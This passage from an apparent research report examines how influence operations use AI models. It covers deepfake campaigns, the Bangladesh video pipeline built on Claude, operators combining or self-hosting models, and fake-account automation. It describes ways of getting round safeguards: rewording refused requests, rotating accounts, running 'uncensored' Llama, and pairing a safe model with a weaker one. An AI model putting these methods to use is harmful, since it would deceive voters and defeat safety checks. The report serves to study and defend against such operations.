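In 2025 the Russian-origin group "Stop News" used an AI-generated newsreader on its YouTube and TikTok channels, shown between clips of events in Africa. The newsreader praised Russia and changed appearance during the year. OpenAI could not tell whose software the operators had used to make the newsreader segments.

Each channel had about 1,900 followers. OpenAI counted 56 videos on TikTok, with an average of 105 likes. The most popular had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87. On YouTube, 50 videos had about 255,000 views, an average of about 5,100 per video. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that journalists had cited them. The group's main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

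OpenAI also lowered its rating of the operation from Category Three to Category Two on the Breakout Scale. It had based the original rating largely on what looked like partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the operators had probably added content to those sites without the owners' knowledge.

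In 2024 the group's operators used ChatGPT to make an unusually large number of images, but a year later they rarely asked for one. VIGINUM also saw a drastic fall in the group's AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports on it. The agency had no access to ChatGPT's logs, so its finding suggests that the operators had not simply switched to another company's image generator.

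### Fakes for fact-checkers

A fake can be useful to an operator even if it fools no one. *Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish software company CheckFirst, describes a pro-Russian campaign that sent emails and social media messages to more than 800 organisations, many of them news outlets, asking them to check dubious claims, mostly about Ukraine, France and Germany. The operators had made the fakes themselves. CheckFirst concluded that they wanted to waste journalists' time and perhaps spread the claims through articles debunking them.

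Other researchers call the same campaign Matryoshka. Between September 2024 and its third report on Matryoshka, CheckFirst recorded over 700 more emails and nearly 600 fake items, which used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* puts the number of fake items at 587 in eight months, most of them made with the help of AI.

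Hardly anyone outside newsrooms seems to have paid attention to Operation Overload. *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined about 300 of the campaign's accounts in the second quarter of 2025. On X, 70% of the posts impersonated news organisations. X removed 73% of the posts in the sample, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90%. The remaining posts showed few signs of real readers, and one on TikTok had nearly ten times as many likes as views. ISD advised against publicising the campaign again unless it won real engagement, changed its tactics or produced data that could help platforms detect it.

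The Matryoshka campaign turned to the American midterms in September 2026. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg on AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats, some of which promoted the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the clips to Matryoshka. Graphika attributed a set of videos about Democratic Senate candidates to the same campaign. Some were styled as reports by CNN, the BBC or *The New York Times*. According to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), the Senate videos contained false or unsubstantiated claims of corruption and antisemitism and covered races in at least nine states.

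Some of the posts appeared to have large audiences because operators had inflated the view counts, according to Bloomberg findings reported in Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026). A clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour, but then the count stopped moving, and almost nobody liked or reposted it.

### The accuser videos

Storm-1516 is a separate Russian operation, which researchers have linked to military intelligence. It specialises in staged videos in which an apparently ordinary person accuses a politician. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account with few followers posted two videos falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual assault. The speaker claimed to be his former student.

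NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how the accusation spread. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. All three had spread Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then shared the three accounts' posts in replies to politicians and journalists. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

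Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, counted roughly 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours. Meduza cites a later figure of more than 1.3 million for one post. These views probably matter more than those of the celebrity clips because influencers with established audiences shared the video. But bots shared it first, so some of the views may not have come from people.

Clemson, Graphika and Alethea attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516. Graphika thought the operators had probably used AI. Linvill said the group typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces.

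Another video targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes it as a fake newscast with pictures of Brown's former staff. One of them, a former intern, said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, called the video a "fairly low-tech fake". Linvill connected the new videos to Storm-1516 partly because the accounts that shared them had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material. X removed the first posts, but copies, some with hundreds of shares, were still online a week after the Talarico videos appeared.

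Some AI products repeated the Talarico accusation as well. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview did too, and cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, explains that when a claim first appears, no reliable source has yet rebutted it. She doubts that Storm-1516 deliberately targeted the chatbots.

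Two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said that a classified report confirmed Russia's role and showed that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. In September, American officials had described the campaign as less extensive and coordinated than some earlier ones. The published figures cover views and shares, not whether the videos changed any votes.

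### A bombing on video before it was over

The fake that came closest to shaping news coverage of a major event appeared during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, describes a network it calls PRISONBREAK, made up of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The operators created the accounts in 2023 but hardly used them until January 2025.

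On 23 June, between 11:17 and 12:18 local time, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video that seemed to show the explosion at the prison's entrance. The first apparently genuine video that the researchers found on X went up a minute later and showed the aftermath. Several international news outlets republished the fake video before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. Their republication alone would put the video in Category Four under Nimmo's definition.

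Starting at 12:36, the accounts told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them that the area was safe. Israeli aircraft had been bombing the area 18 minutes earlier. One of these posts, which included a second, professionally edited video, got 46,000 views, but the rest got almost none. The campaign failed to draw people to the prison.

The timing was the main clue to who was responsible. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that the operators knew about the strike in advance and that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely running the accounts.

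The network's other AI videos were less convincing. In one that showed people queuing at cash machines, one person's body blurred and lost its shape. In August the accounts shared a version of a protest song with AI-generated images of three Iranian singers. One singer's neck tattoo vanished in some shots and appeared twice in others. The song's video had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab wrote its report.

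### Can viewers tell?

People watching at home are worse at spotting fakes than investigators who can go through a video frame by frame. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes an experiment at Utah Valley University in which participants watched either a real or a synthetic video. There was no statistically significant difference in how much the two changed people's opinions. Participants rated the synthetic speakers as at least as credible as the real ones, and no group, whatever its politics, could reliably identify a deepfake. The most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong.

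As with the DC Weekly articles, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the fake and genuine recordings are equally persuasive. The experiment also compares a fake with a genuine recording, whereas an operator chooses between a deepfake and something cheaper, such as an actor, a doctored screenshot or a written post. To test whether deepfakes are worth making, researchers would have to present the same false accusation to several groups, using a different one of these forms for each.

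Two Storm-1516 videos come close to providing that comparison. In 2024 the operation spread a video in which a supposed former student made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Early reports called it a deepfake, but the AI Incident Database now classes it as a "cheap fake", in which someone impersonated a real person without using AI. The video reportedly reached millions of people. The Talarico video, which probably did use AI, reached an audience of the same order of magnitude or smaller. The comparison is loose, because a presidential race attracts more attention than a Senate race and X may have responded to the two videos at different speeds, but it gives no sign that AI brought the operation a larger audience.

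Chatbots are poor at detection too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran on popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including some they had made.

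### Did deepfakes decide an election?

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy think researchers largely overstated, before the 2024 elections, how much AI would make influence operations more sophisticated and better at deceiving voters. They cite Meta's conclusion that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way", and Anthropic's finding that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of Claude's use that year, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US election.

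Safeguards may explain part of this. ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of American politicians in the month before the 2024 election, and Meta's image generator rejected 590,000. But refusals cannot stop an operator who is willing to hire an actor, as the Walz video shows.

Political campaigns also make deepfakes openly. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which an AI-generated Talarico spoke to the camera. The committee did not hide its involvement, so the advertisement was not an influence operation. Disclosure reports will not record any effect such videos have on voters.

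Even if deepfakes perform poorly on average, a single fake at the right moment could be enough. The Evin video is the best evidence for this concern, because it appeared when editors badly wanted pictures and had no others to compare it with. But the event it showed was real, so viewers did not have to change their minds about anything. The same accounts failed when they asked people to act.

The Talarico video appeared two weeks before polling day, with a new accusation and a large audience. If all 1.3 million views had come from different Texan voters, and the video had led one in a hundred to switch from Talarico to his opponent, 13,000 people would have switched and the margin would have moved by 26,000 votes. The real number was almost certainly much smaller, since many of the viewers must have lived elsewhere or opposed him already. Even a shift of 26,000 votes could have decided only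 a very close race. A fake that reached ten times as many people the night before an election would be a more serious threat, and nothing in the record rules one out.

The operators may not be trying to change minds. Linvill told NPR that it is "hard to persuade anybody of anything", and that Russian operations try to reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, thinks that posts in the last days of a campaign are meant to provoke anger or fear and so affect turnout. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss an effect on turnout, because people can decide to vote or stay home without changing their view of either candidate.

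## Joining several AI models and ordinary software

A fake news video needs a script, pictures, a voice and a channel to post it on, and operators rarely get all of these from one product. One possible reason is that models have different abilities, so an operator whose model writes well but cannot make pictures needs another for those. Operators may also use several products because one charges too much, limits how much each account can use, or bans their account, or because a model refuses part of the work.

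Defenders need to know why operators combine models. If operators combine hosted models for their abilities, each company hosts part of the operation and can cut that part off. If they do it to escape refusals, training one model to refuse may only move the work to another.

### One hundred batches of invented news

The operator in Gaibandha, Bangladesh, wanted to reach rural supporters of the Awami League who had limited literacy, so written articles were not enough. In messages Anthropic found, the operator called the stories "hot and aggressive" and said that "no one knows the news is fake". The table shows how a story went from the first request to publication. The last column is partly inference, because Anthropic could see only the work that involved Claude.

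| Step | What the software did | What a person probably still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A program called Claude and asked for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts in Bengali | Write the program, choose emotive topics, open new accounts |
| Pictures | Claude wrote the prompts but could not make the images | Take the prompts to another company's model |
| Storage | Files moved through fixed cloud folders, some of them on Google Drive | Set up the folders |
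| Video | Other software turned the material into audio and video | Check the result, if anyone did |
| Publication | A second script queued videos on YouTube at least a month ahead | Keep the channels running, along with livestreams on Facebook and TikTok |

Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. At 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts per batch, each total equals 100 batches. The totals therefore fit the fixed format, but Anthropic could have counted batches and multiplied, in which case the totals are not independent of each other.

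The operator spread those 100 batches over 29 accounts, fewer than four per account. A person could have typed that many requests by hand. Either each account had a very small allowance or the operator was probably trying not to attract attention. Anthropic says the operator rotated accounts to get around both usage limits and detection.

Each batch had one picture for every headline and a full story for one headline in five, so it looks like the material for a single news bulletin. A hundred bulletins is a modest output compared with that of LKM, the French advertising agency, which published about 30 times as many articles. The script saved the operator some typing, but most of the benefit probably came from having Claude invent 300 stories and from the software that made and scheduled the videos.

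Anthropic says the operation needed minimal human oversight once the operator had set it up. This fits the production of content better than the whole operation, because someone still had to replace banned accounts and choose whom to smear. The fixed format left a recognisable pattern in Anthropic's logs, and the company has built detection based on the operation's behaviour.

Videos matching the output appeared on several Bangladesh-focused channels. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale and found no sign that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels.

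Other operators coordinated their work through shared instructions. People linked to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition movement, used a shared AI agent whose memory files held approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One of them loaded the movement's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved material and reviewers passed it up to managers. In a case it does not identify, Anthropic also found an operator building a course to teach this kind of workflow.

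### Scripts from one company, pictures from another

The operator in Gaibandha had a clear reason to use a second model, since Claude could not make images. Two Russian-origin operations also split their work between companies, but their reasons are less clear.

For its most elaborate videos, the "Stop News" group had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, cut it into two-sentence pieces, write a video prompt for each piece, and translate the whole script into French. OpenAI matched the prompts to scenes in a TikTok video praising Russia's Africa Corps, but could not tell which model had made the scenes. The misspelling in that video's French caption was apparently introduced after ChatGPT had done its part.

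The other operation, which OpenAI named "No Bell", wrote about African politics for Facebook pages and news websites. Its user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted detailed edits in Russian and attributed them to a manager. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that its aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

The user sometimes asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. The user also had ChatGPT alter a picture that Gemini appeared to have made, and the result became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

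In both operations, OpenAI's products could have done some of the visual work. Stop News had made many images with ChatGPT in 2024, and a user linked to the Russian network Rybar made promotional videos with OpenAI's video model, Sora. The operators may have preferred the other companies' results or found them cheaper. OpenAI does not report that either group gave a reason.

The second model did little to extend No Bell's reach. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. The operation did better with text, which it placed on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. A photograph that websites presented as Godsin also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI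 put the operation at the low end of Category Four because of the articles.

Some operators may have moved between companies instead of combining their models. OpenAI linked the influence-as-a-service network that Anthropic exposed in March 2025 to "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The Kenyan operator also used both companies' services. These operators may have switched companies to regain access to a model after a ban, but the evidence would look the same if they had used both all along.

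### The campaign ChatGPT would not plan

In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI, the user proposed six elements:

- negative comments about Takaichi
- criticism of her position on immigration, including complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents
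- anger over the cost of living
- accusations of far-right sympathies
- anger over American tariffs
- favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report described a campaign that had the first five elements and lacked only Inner Mongolia.

This is the best evidence in the disclosure reports of an operation that continued after a refusal, but it does not show that another model took over the planning. The user had already written the outline, so ChatGPT withheld only advice on improving it, and people could have done the rest. OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user pasted the report into ChatGPT.

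Other AI tools probably made some of the pictures. On the Japanese art site Pixiv, an account using the campaign's hashtag listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI's models do not appear to have made them. Another meme showed Takaichi pasted into a photograph of a nationalist leader, which takes only ordinary editing software. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had only 108 views, and no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

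In one monthly report, the same user said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are language models and YOLOv8 detects objects in images, so the teams apparently wanted different abilities as well as models outside American control. OpenAI could not confirm the user's account, but it is plausible because OpenAI had earlier caught users in China trying to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

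### A server in a rented flat

Much firmer evidence of self-hosted models comes from CopyCop, a network of fake news websites that spreads stories for Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the videos accusing James Talarico. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security intelligence company Recorded Future counted more than 300 sites that the network had set up that year. The company attributes them to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, and says he had support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

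The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* says that the centre built a server to host its AI tools because foreign hosting services would have blocked its work. It says the GRU helped pay for the server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* cites a Bloomberg investigation in which Ukrainian intelligence said GRU Unit 29155 funded the servers and video tools. Both governments oppose Russia and published their conclusions without the underlying records, but Dougan's own words support part of their account.

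At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He also mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train such models further. In a French television interview, he showed a program that used Ollama, a tool for running models on your own computer. Recorded Future found a login page for similar software on a website linked to Dougan.

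Recorded Future also looked at sentences that the operators had left in published articles by mistake. One gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The company took this as a sign of a Llama 3 model and named two versions that had been modified to remove refusals. But Llama 3's listed cutoff is March 2023, and models are often wrong about their own training, so this clue is weaker than Dougan's statements.

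### Which model wrote the articles?

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tested the Llama claim without relying on Dougan. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites and compared them with 2,385 articles from the mainstream French press. They then had seven models rewrite both sets. The method assumes that a model changes AI-written text less than human text, because AI-written text already resembles what it would produce. The researchers scored each rewrite with this formula:

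score = 1 − d / L

Here *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the original into the rewrite, and *L* is the length of the longer text. An unchanged article scores 1. A rewrite that changes 300 characters of a 1,000-character article and keeps the same length scores 0.7.

All three Llama models that Recorded Future had named changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as did a model from the French company Mistral and another model based on it. Google's Gemma did the opposite, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. The strongest result came from the Mistral model, which nobody had suspected, so the test is consistent with CopyCop having used Llama but cannot single Llama out. The two sets of articles also differ in content, not only authorship, since one is propaganda and the other is ordinary news.

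Icard and colleagues used another model to search for stray instructions and comments that the operators had mistakenly left in the articles. It flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites. Nobody checked these results against human judgements, so the counts are approximate. Some articles contained the writing model's description of itself as an expert with more than 30 years' experience, and others switched into English.

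One CopyCop article still contained a checklist of ten instructions, with a note on how the model had followed each. The instructions included rewriting the source in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and writing favourably about Putin. The wider collection of CopyCop articles fits these instructions. Quotations made up 11% of their sentences, compared with 32% in the mainstream press, and the articles were more negative.

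### Why CopyCop runs its own models

Access and refusals both help to explain CopyCop's choice. The Treasury describes a risk that companies would cut the network off, and Dougan complained that models would not take Russia's side. Cost is a poor explanation. Politology's ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost a little over €20 a month each, though producing thousands of articles would have needed a more expensive service. The GRU was helping to pay for a server and an apartment, and nothing in the evidence suggests that CopyCop was trying to save money.

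Running its own models seems to have lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles. LKM's software could publish Claude's articles unedited, but Recorded Future found CopyCop articles containing the model's confused replies to instructions for a fixed format, including a request for more context. The company thinks removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following other instructions.

CopyCop could tolerate this because most of its articles, like DC Weekly's, were filler that a weak model could write. Recorded Future identified 35 American-themed sites in April 2025, and only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news.

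### Two models in the laboratory

CopyCop replaced hosted models. Researchers have studied a different approach, combining a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that accepts them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this on four tasks: writing software with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets to turn particular people against a politician. The table gives success rates for some of the model pairs.

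| Task | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed software (Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus) | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Flawed software (Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus) | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus) | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

The first row shows the largest gain, which the researchers emphasise. Mistral 7B could do a quarter of the software tasks by itself, so the strong model only doubled its success. Some pairs gained nothing. For example, Mixtral 8x7B scored 25% on the software tasks by itself and 24% with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models. Pairs generally did better when either model was more capable.

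GPT-4 graded the software and the scripts, so the grades may contain errors that a security expert would have caught. The researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which model had produced each one.

The test closest to an influence operation is also the least realistic. GPT-4 simulated Twitter users and judged whether tweets had lowered their opinion of a politician. The users' histories came from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so GPT-4 was imitating fake people. Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus together did better than either model alone, by 5% when the tweets had to sway one user and by 33% when they had to sway two at once. This supports the idea that a second model helps more with harder tasks, but it doesn't show how real readers would respond.

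### What a single model's test misses

Jones and colleagues conclude that developers cannot establish a model's safety by testing it alone. Claude 3 Opus completed none of the flawed software tasks by itself, so by that measure it was safe. Its effect on someone who already had Llama 2 70B was much larger:

added success = success with both models − success with the weaker model alone = 43% − 3% = 40 percentage points

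The same calculation would give a small number for much propaganda, because an operator whose model can already write a passable article gains little from a second one that writes slightly better. GPT-3 was already close to human propagandists in Goldstein and colleagues' survey, and CopyCop's models were good enough for padding. The gain should be larger where the weaker model fails, for example with a rare language, complicated software or a detailed file on an official. Nobody has measured the gain on such tasks.

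None of the influence operations described here clearly used the laboratory arrangement. The Chinese unit came closest to reversing it, using local models for the sensitive work and ChatGPT for the paperwork. In Gaibandha, Claude wrote the false stories itself, so the operator did not need to get around a refusal.

The absence is weak evidence, because the strong model's part of such work would look harmless to its developer. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the misuse it finds falls in a grey zone of requests that anyone might make, such as translating a text or building a website.

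The disclosed cases therefore most clearly support differences in ability as the reason for using several models, though only the Gaibandha operator plainly had no alternative. CopyCop is good evidence that fear of being blocked or refused can lead an operation to run models on its own hardware. When hosted models refused a request, operators often reworded it and kept using the same model, as the Turkish company's staff did with Claude. None of these cases shows an operator choosing a second model because it was cheaper.

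### Where one company can break the chain

A developer can stop the part of a pipeline that passes through its service. Without Claude, the operator in Gaibandha had no new headlines to turn into video unless they opened a thirtieth account or switched to another company's model. The developer may also see traces of other tools in the prompts, such as No Bell's requests for Gemini, and can warn their makers. OpenAI's warning about the Kenyan operator and Meta's about No Bell each led to bans by another company.

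Claude's refusals protect people most when the operator has no easy substitute. A more permissive model could have written the accusations that it refused to write in Bangui, and the people behind the Takaichi campaign could use colleagues and local models instead.

AI developers cannot ban CopyCop's server, so governments and companies that host or register websites have had to act against the network instead. The Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and the European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. All the French sites that Icard and colleagues studied have shut down. But the operation was still active in April 2026, when Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reported that Bloomberg had counted more than 190 of the network's fabrications. One of the latest was a fake BBC report that a stolen Cézanne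 had been found in Volodymyr Zelensky's office.

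## Fake accounts and automation

CopyCop can fill hundreds of websites from one server. Running a network of fake social media accounts takes more work, because each account needs a name, a picture and a history, and someone has to log in and decide what it does next. Operators have automated part of this work with software and, in a few cases, with AI models.

### Five degrees of automation

Disclosed operations differ in how much work a person does between the model's draft and the public post. The table lists them from most human work to least.

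| Degree of automation | What people still do | Disclosed case |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting | Copy the model's text and post it | In Kenya, Claude packaged batches of 50 tweets with a button that copied them all |
| Posting by script | Write the script and feed it material | In Gaibandha, Bangladesh, a script queued videos on YouTube |
| Account management software | Set targets on a dashboard | The Turkish company's platform for Malaysia ran about 1,000 X accounts |
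| A model that picks each action | Invent the personas and set their politics | A network that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 had Claude choose when to comment |
| An agent with stored instructions | Write the instructions and approve the results | People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition movement MEK shared one agent |

Many disclosed operations appear to be near the top of the table, including the campaign in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), where ChatGPT drafted the content. Some may also have used posting scripts that the developer never saw.

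Automating an influence operation saves labour but does not necessarily help it reach an audience. Anthropic rated the far more elaborate Malaysian platform Category Two on the Breakout Scale, below the scripted Bangladeshi videos at Category Three and above the pasted Kenyan tweets at Category One.

### The model that chose when to comment

One network from 2025 was an influence-as-a-service business with about 100 personas on Facebook and X. According to The Hacker News (2025), the personas mostly took moderate political positions and engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns, which it thought served different clients, but it did not learn who ran the network or who was paying.

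The personas' causes had little in common. Some praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others supported Albanian political figures, promoted development projects in Kenya, or talked to Iranians about cultural identity.

The operators kept a record of each persona in JSON, a text format that software can read. It covered the persona's traits, its past exchanges and the themes it was supposed to push. Anthropic's description suggests that the system worked roughly like this:

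1. The software showed Claude a post by a real user, together with a persona's political profile.
2. Claude decided whether the persona should comment, like the post or share it.
3. For a comment, Claude wrote a reply in the persona's language and voice. It also wrote prompts for two image generators.
4. The software carried out the action and updated the persona's record.

A simple bot follows a fixed rule, such as sharing every post that contains a certain hashtag, and accounts that follow the same rule behave alike. A model that reads each post can make a persona like one post and argue with the next. Anthropic considered this use of a model the most novel part of the operation. The operators also set up the personas to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm.

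If the personas made 30,000 comments and a person would have needed two minutes to read each post and reply in character, doing the work by hand would have taken 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. A team of five could have done it in five weeks. The saving is worthwhile for a small company but would matter little to a state that already employs hundreds of operators.

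The number of accounts was not unusual either. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that Meta linked 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts to a single Israeli company, STOIC. In June 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Twitter disclosed 23,750 accounts tied to the Chinese government. The tens of thousands of real accounts measure the personas' activity, not how many people answered or changed their minds.

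### Malaysia, constituency by constituency

Anthropic traced the Malaysian platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Its operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build dashboards for running the fake accounts and tracking their results. Other software made new accounts look established before the operation used them.

The operator also loaded census data, election data and millions of voter records into a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It concentrated on race, religion and royalty, among the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. The rest of the platform consisted of the fake news site Malaysia Pulse, whose web address dates from May 2026, and dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

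Much of what is known about the platform's power comes from the people selling it, so the claims need sorting.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The platform was a "military-grade" system for political operations | The seller's documents | None beyond the documents |
| It defended clients against disinformation | The seller's public image | Anthropic found fake accounts, invented news and false dossiers |
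| A senior official's account gained millions of views | The platform's dashboard | Anthropic could not verify the figure |
| It ran about 1,000 fake X accounts | Anthropic | The operator's sessions with Claude, and accounts that Anthropic traced on X |
| It could target voters in 222 constituencies | Anthropic | Anthropic saw the system and its data, but reported no evidence that it swayed any voters |
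| BBS sold access to the platform | Anthropic | Anthropic found "clear links" to the company, which denies involvement |

The view counts are the least reliable of these. The dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister's account. A thousand fake accounts could produce that many if each viewed his posts a thousand times. A total in the millions might therefore include very few voters, or none.

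The voter targeting also went well beyond what the accounts could use. Spread evenly, 1,000 accounts would come to four or five per constituency, enough to post about a local grievance but hardly enough to imitate a local movement. A party with canvassers or an advertising budget might have found the voter profiles more useful than the accounts.

BBS published its denial on 11 September. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company planned to file a criminal complaint and was investigating whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. Such misuse could explain some of the links Anthropic found, but the company's account contradicts Anthropic's conclusion that BBS itself sold the service.

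In Malaysia, politicians from the Barisan Nasional coalition wanted a joint investigation and stronger laws before the next general election, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). The communications regulator, MCMC, said it would seek clarification. By mid-November the government had asked Anthropic for information, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026). On 23 November, the deputy communications minister told parliament that the inquiry had made no progress because Anthropic had not replied. A member of parliament complained of having heard the same answer on 11 November, according to Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026).

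Anthropic says the platform's operator tried to win a contract with the regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. The regulator would probably need Anthropic's records to identify the operator's clients.

### Instructions that outlast a session

A language model has no record of earlier sessions unless software supplies one. Operators therefore keep instructions in a file that their software gives the model in each new session. Anthropic found such files reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

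Some of the files, like the Emirati operator's, set out doctrine. Others listed banned words, approved news sources, and rules for managing accounts and avoiding detection. An agent's memory can also be updated during the work, so a correction made in one session can apply to all later ones.

In an ordinary propaganda office, a supervisor has to explain the political line to each writer and correct those who stray. With a shared file, the supervisor adds a word to the banned list once, and the model should avoid it for everyone who uses the file. A new recruit needs access to the agent but very little training. Anthropic concluded that people producing content this way "never needed to coordinate with or even know one another".

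Proving who is in charge also becomes harder. The accounts that Anthropic linked to the MEK shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, yet the same playbook appeared in all their workspaces. Anthropic thought someone was probably assigning the work centrally but could not tell how much control they had.

The arrangement has drawbacks for operators. A developer that finds a doctrine file in one account can look for the same text in others. Mistakes in the file spread as easily as corrections. The agent also keeps following the plan in the file, so unless it can judge whether the plan is working, a person has to notice when it isn't and rewrite it.

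### What simulated campaigns measured

Researchers have used small simulated social networks of language-model agents to test how AI accounts might coordinate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) told ten agents to promote a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, and half of them leaned towards the campaign's side.

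In the first version, the campaign agents were told only their goal. In the second, they were also told which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which another agent ranked and turned into a shared strategy. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Average result | Goal only | Knew their teammates | Planned together |
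|---|---|---|---|
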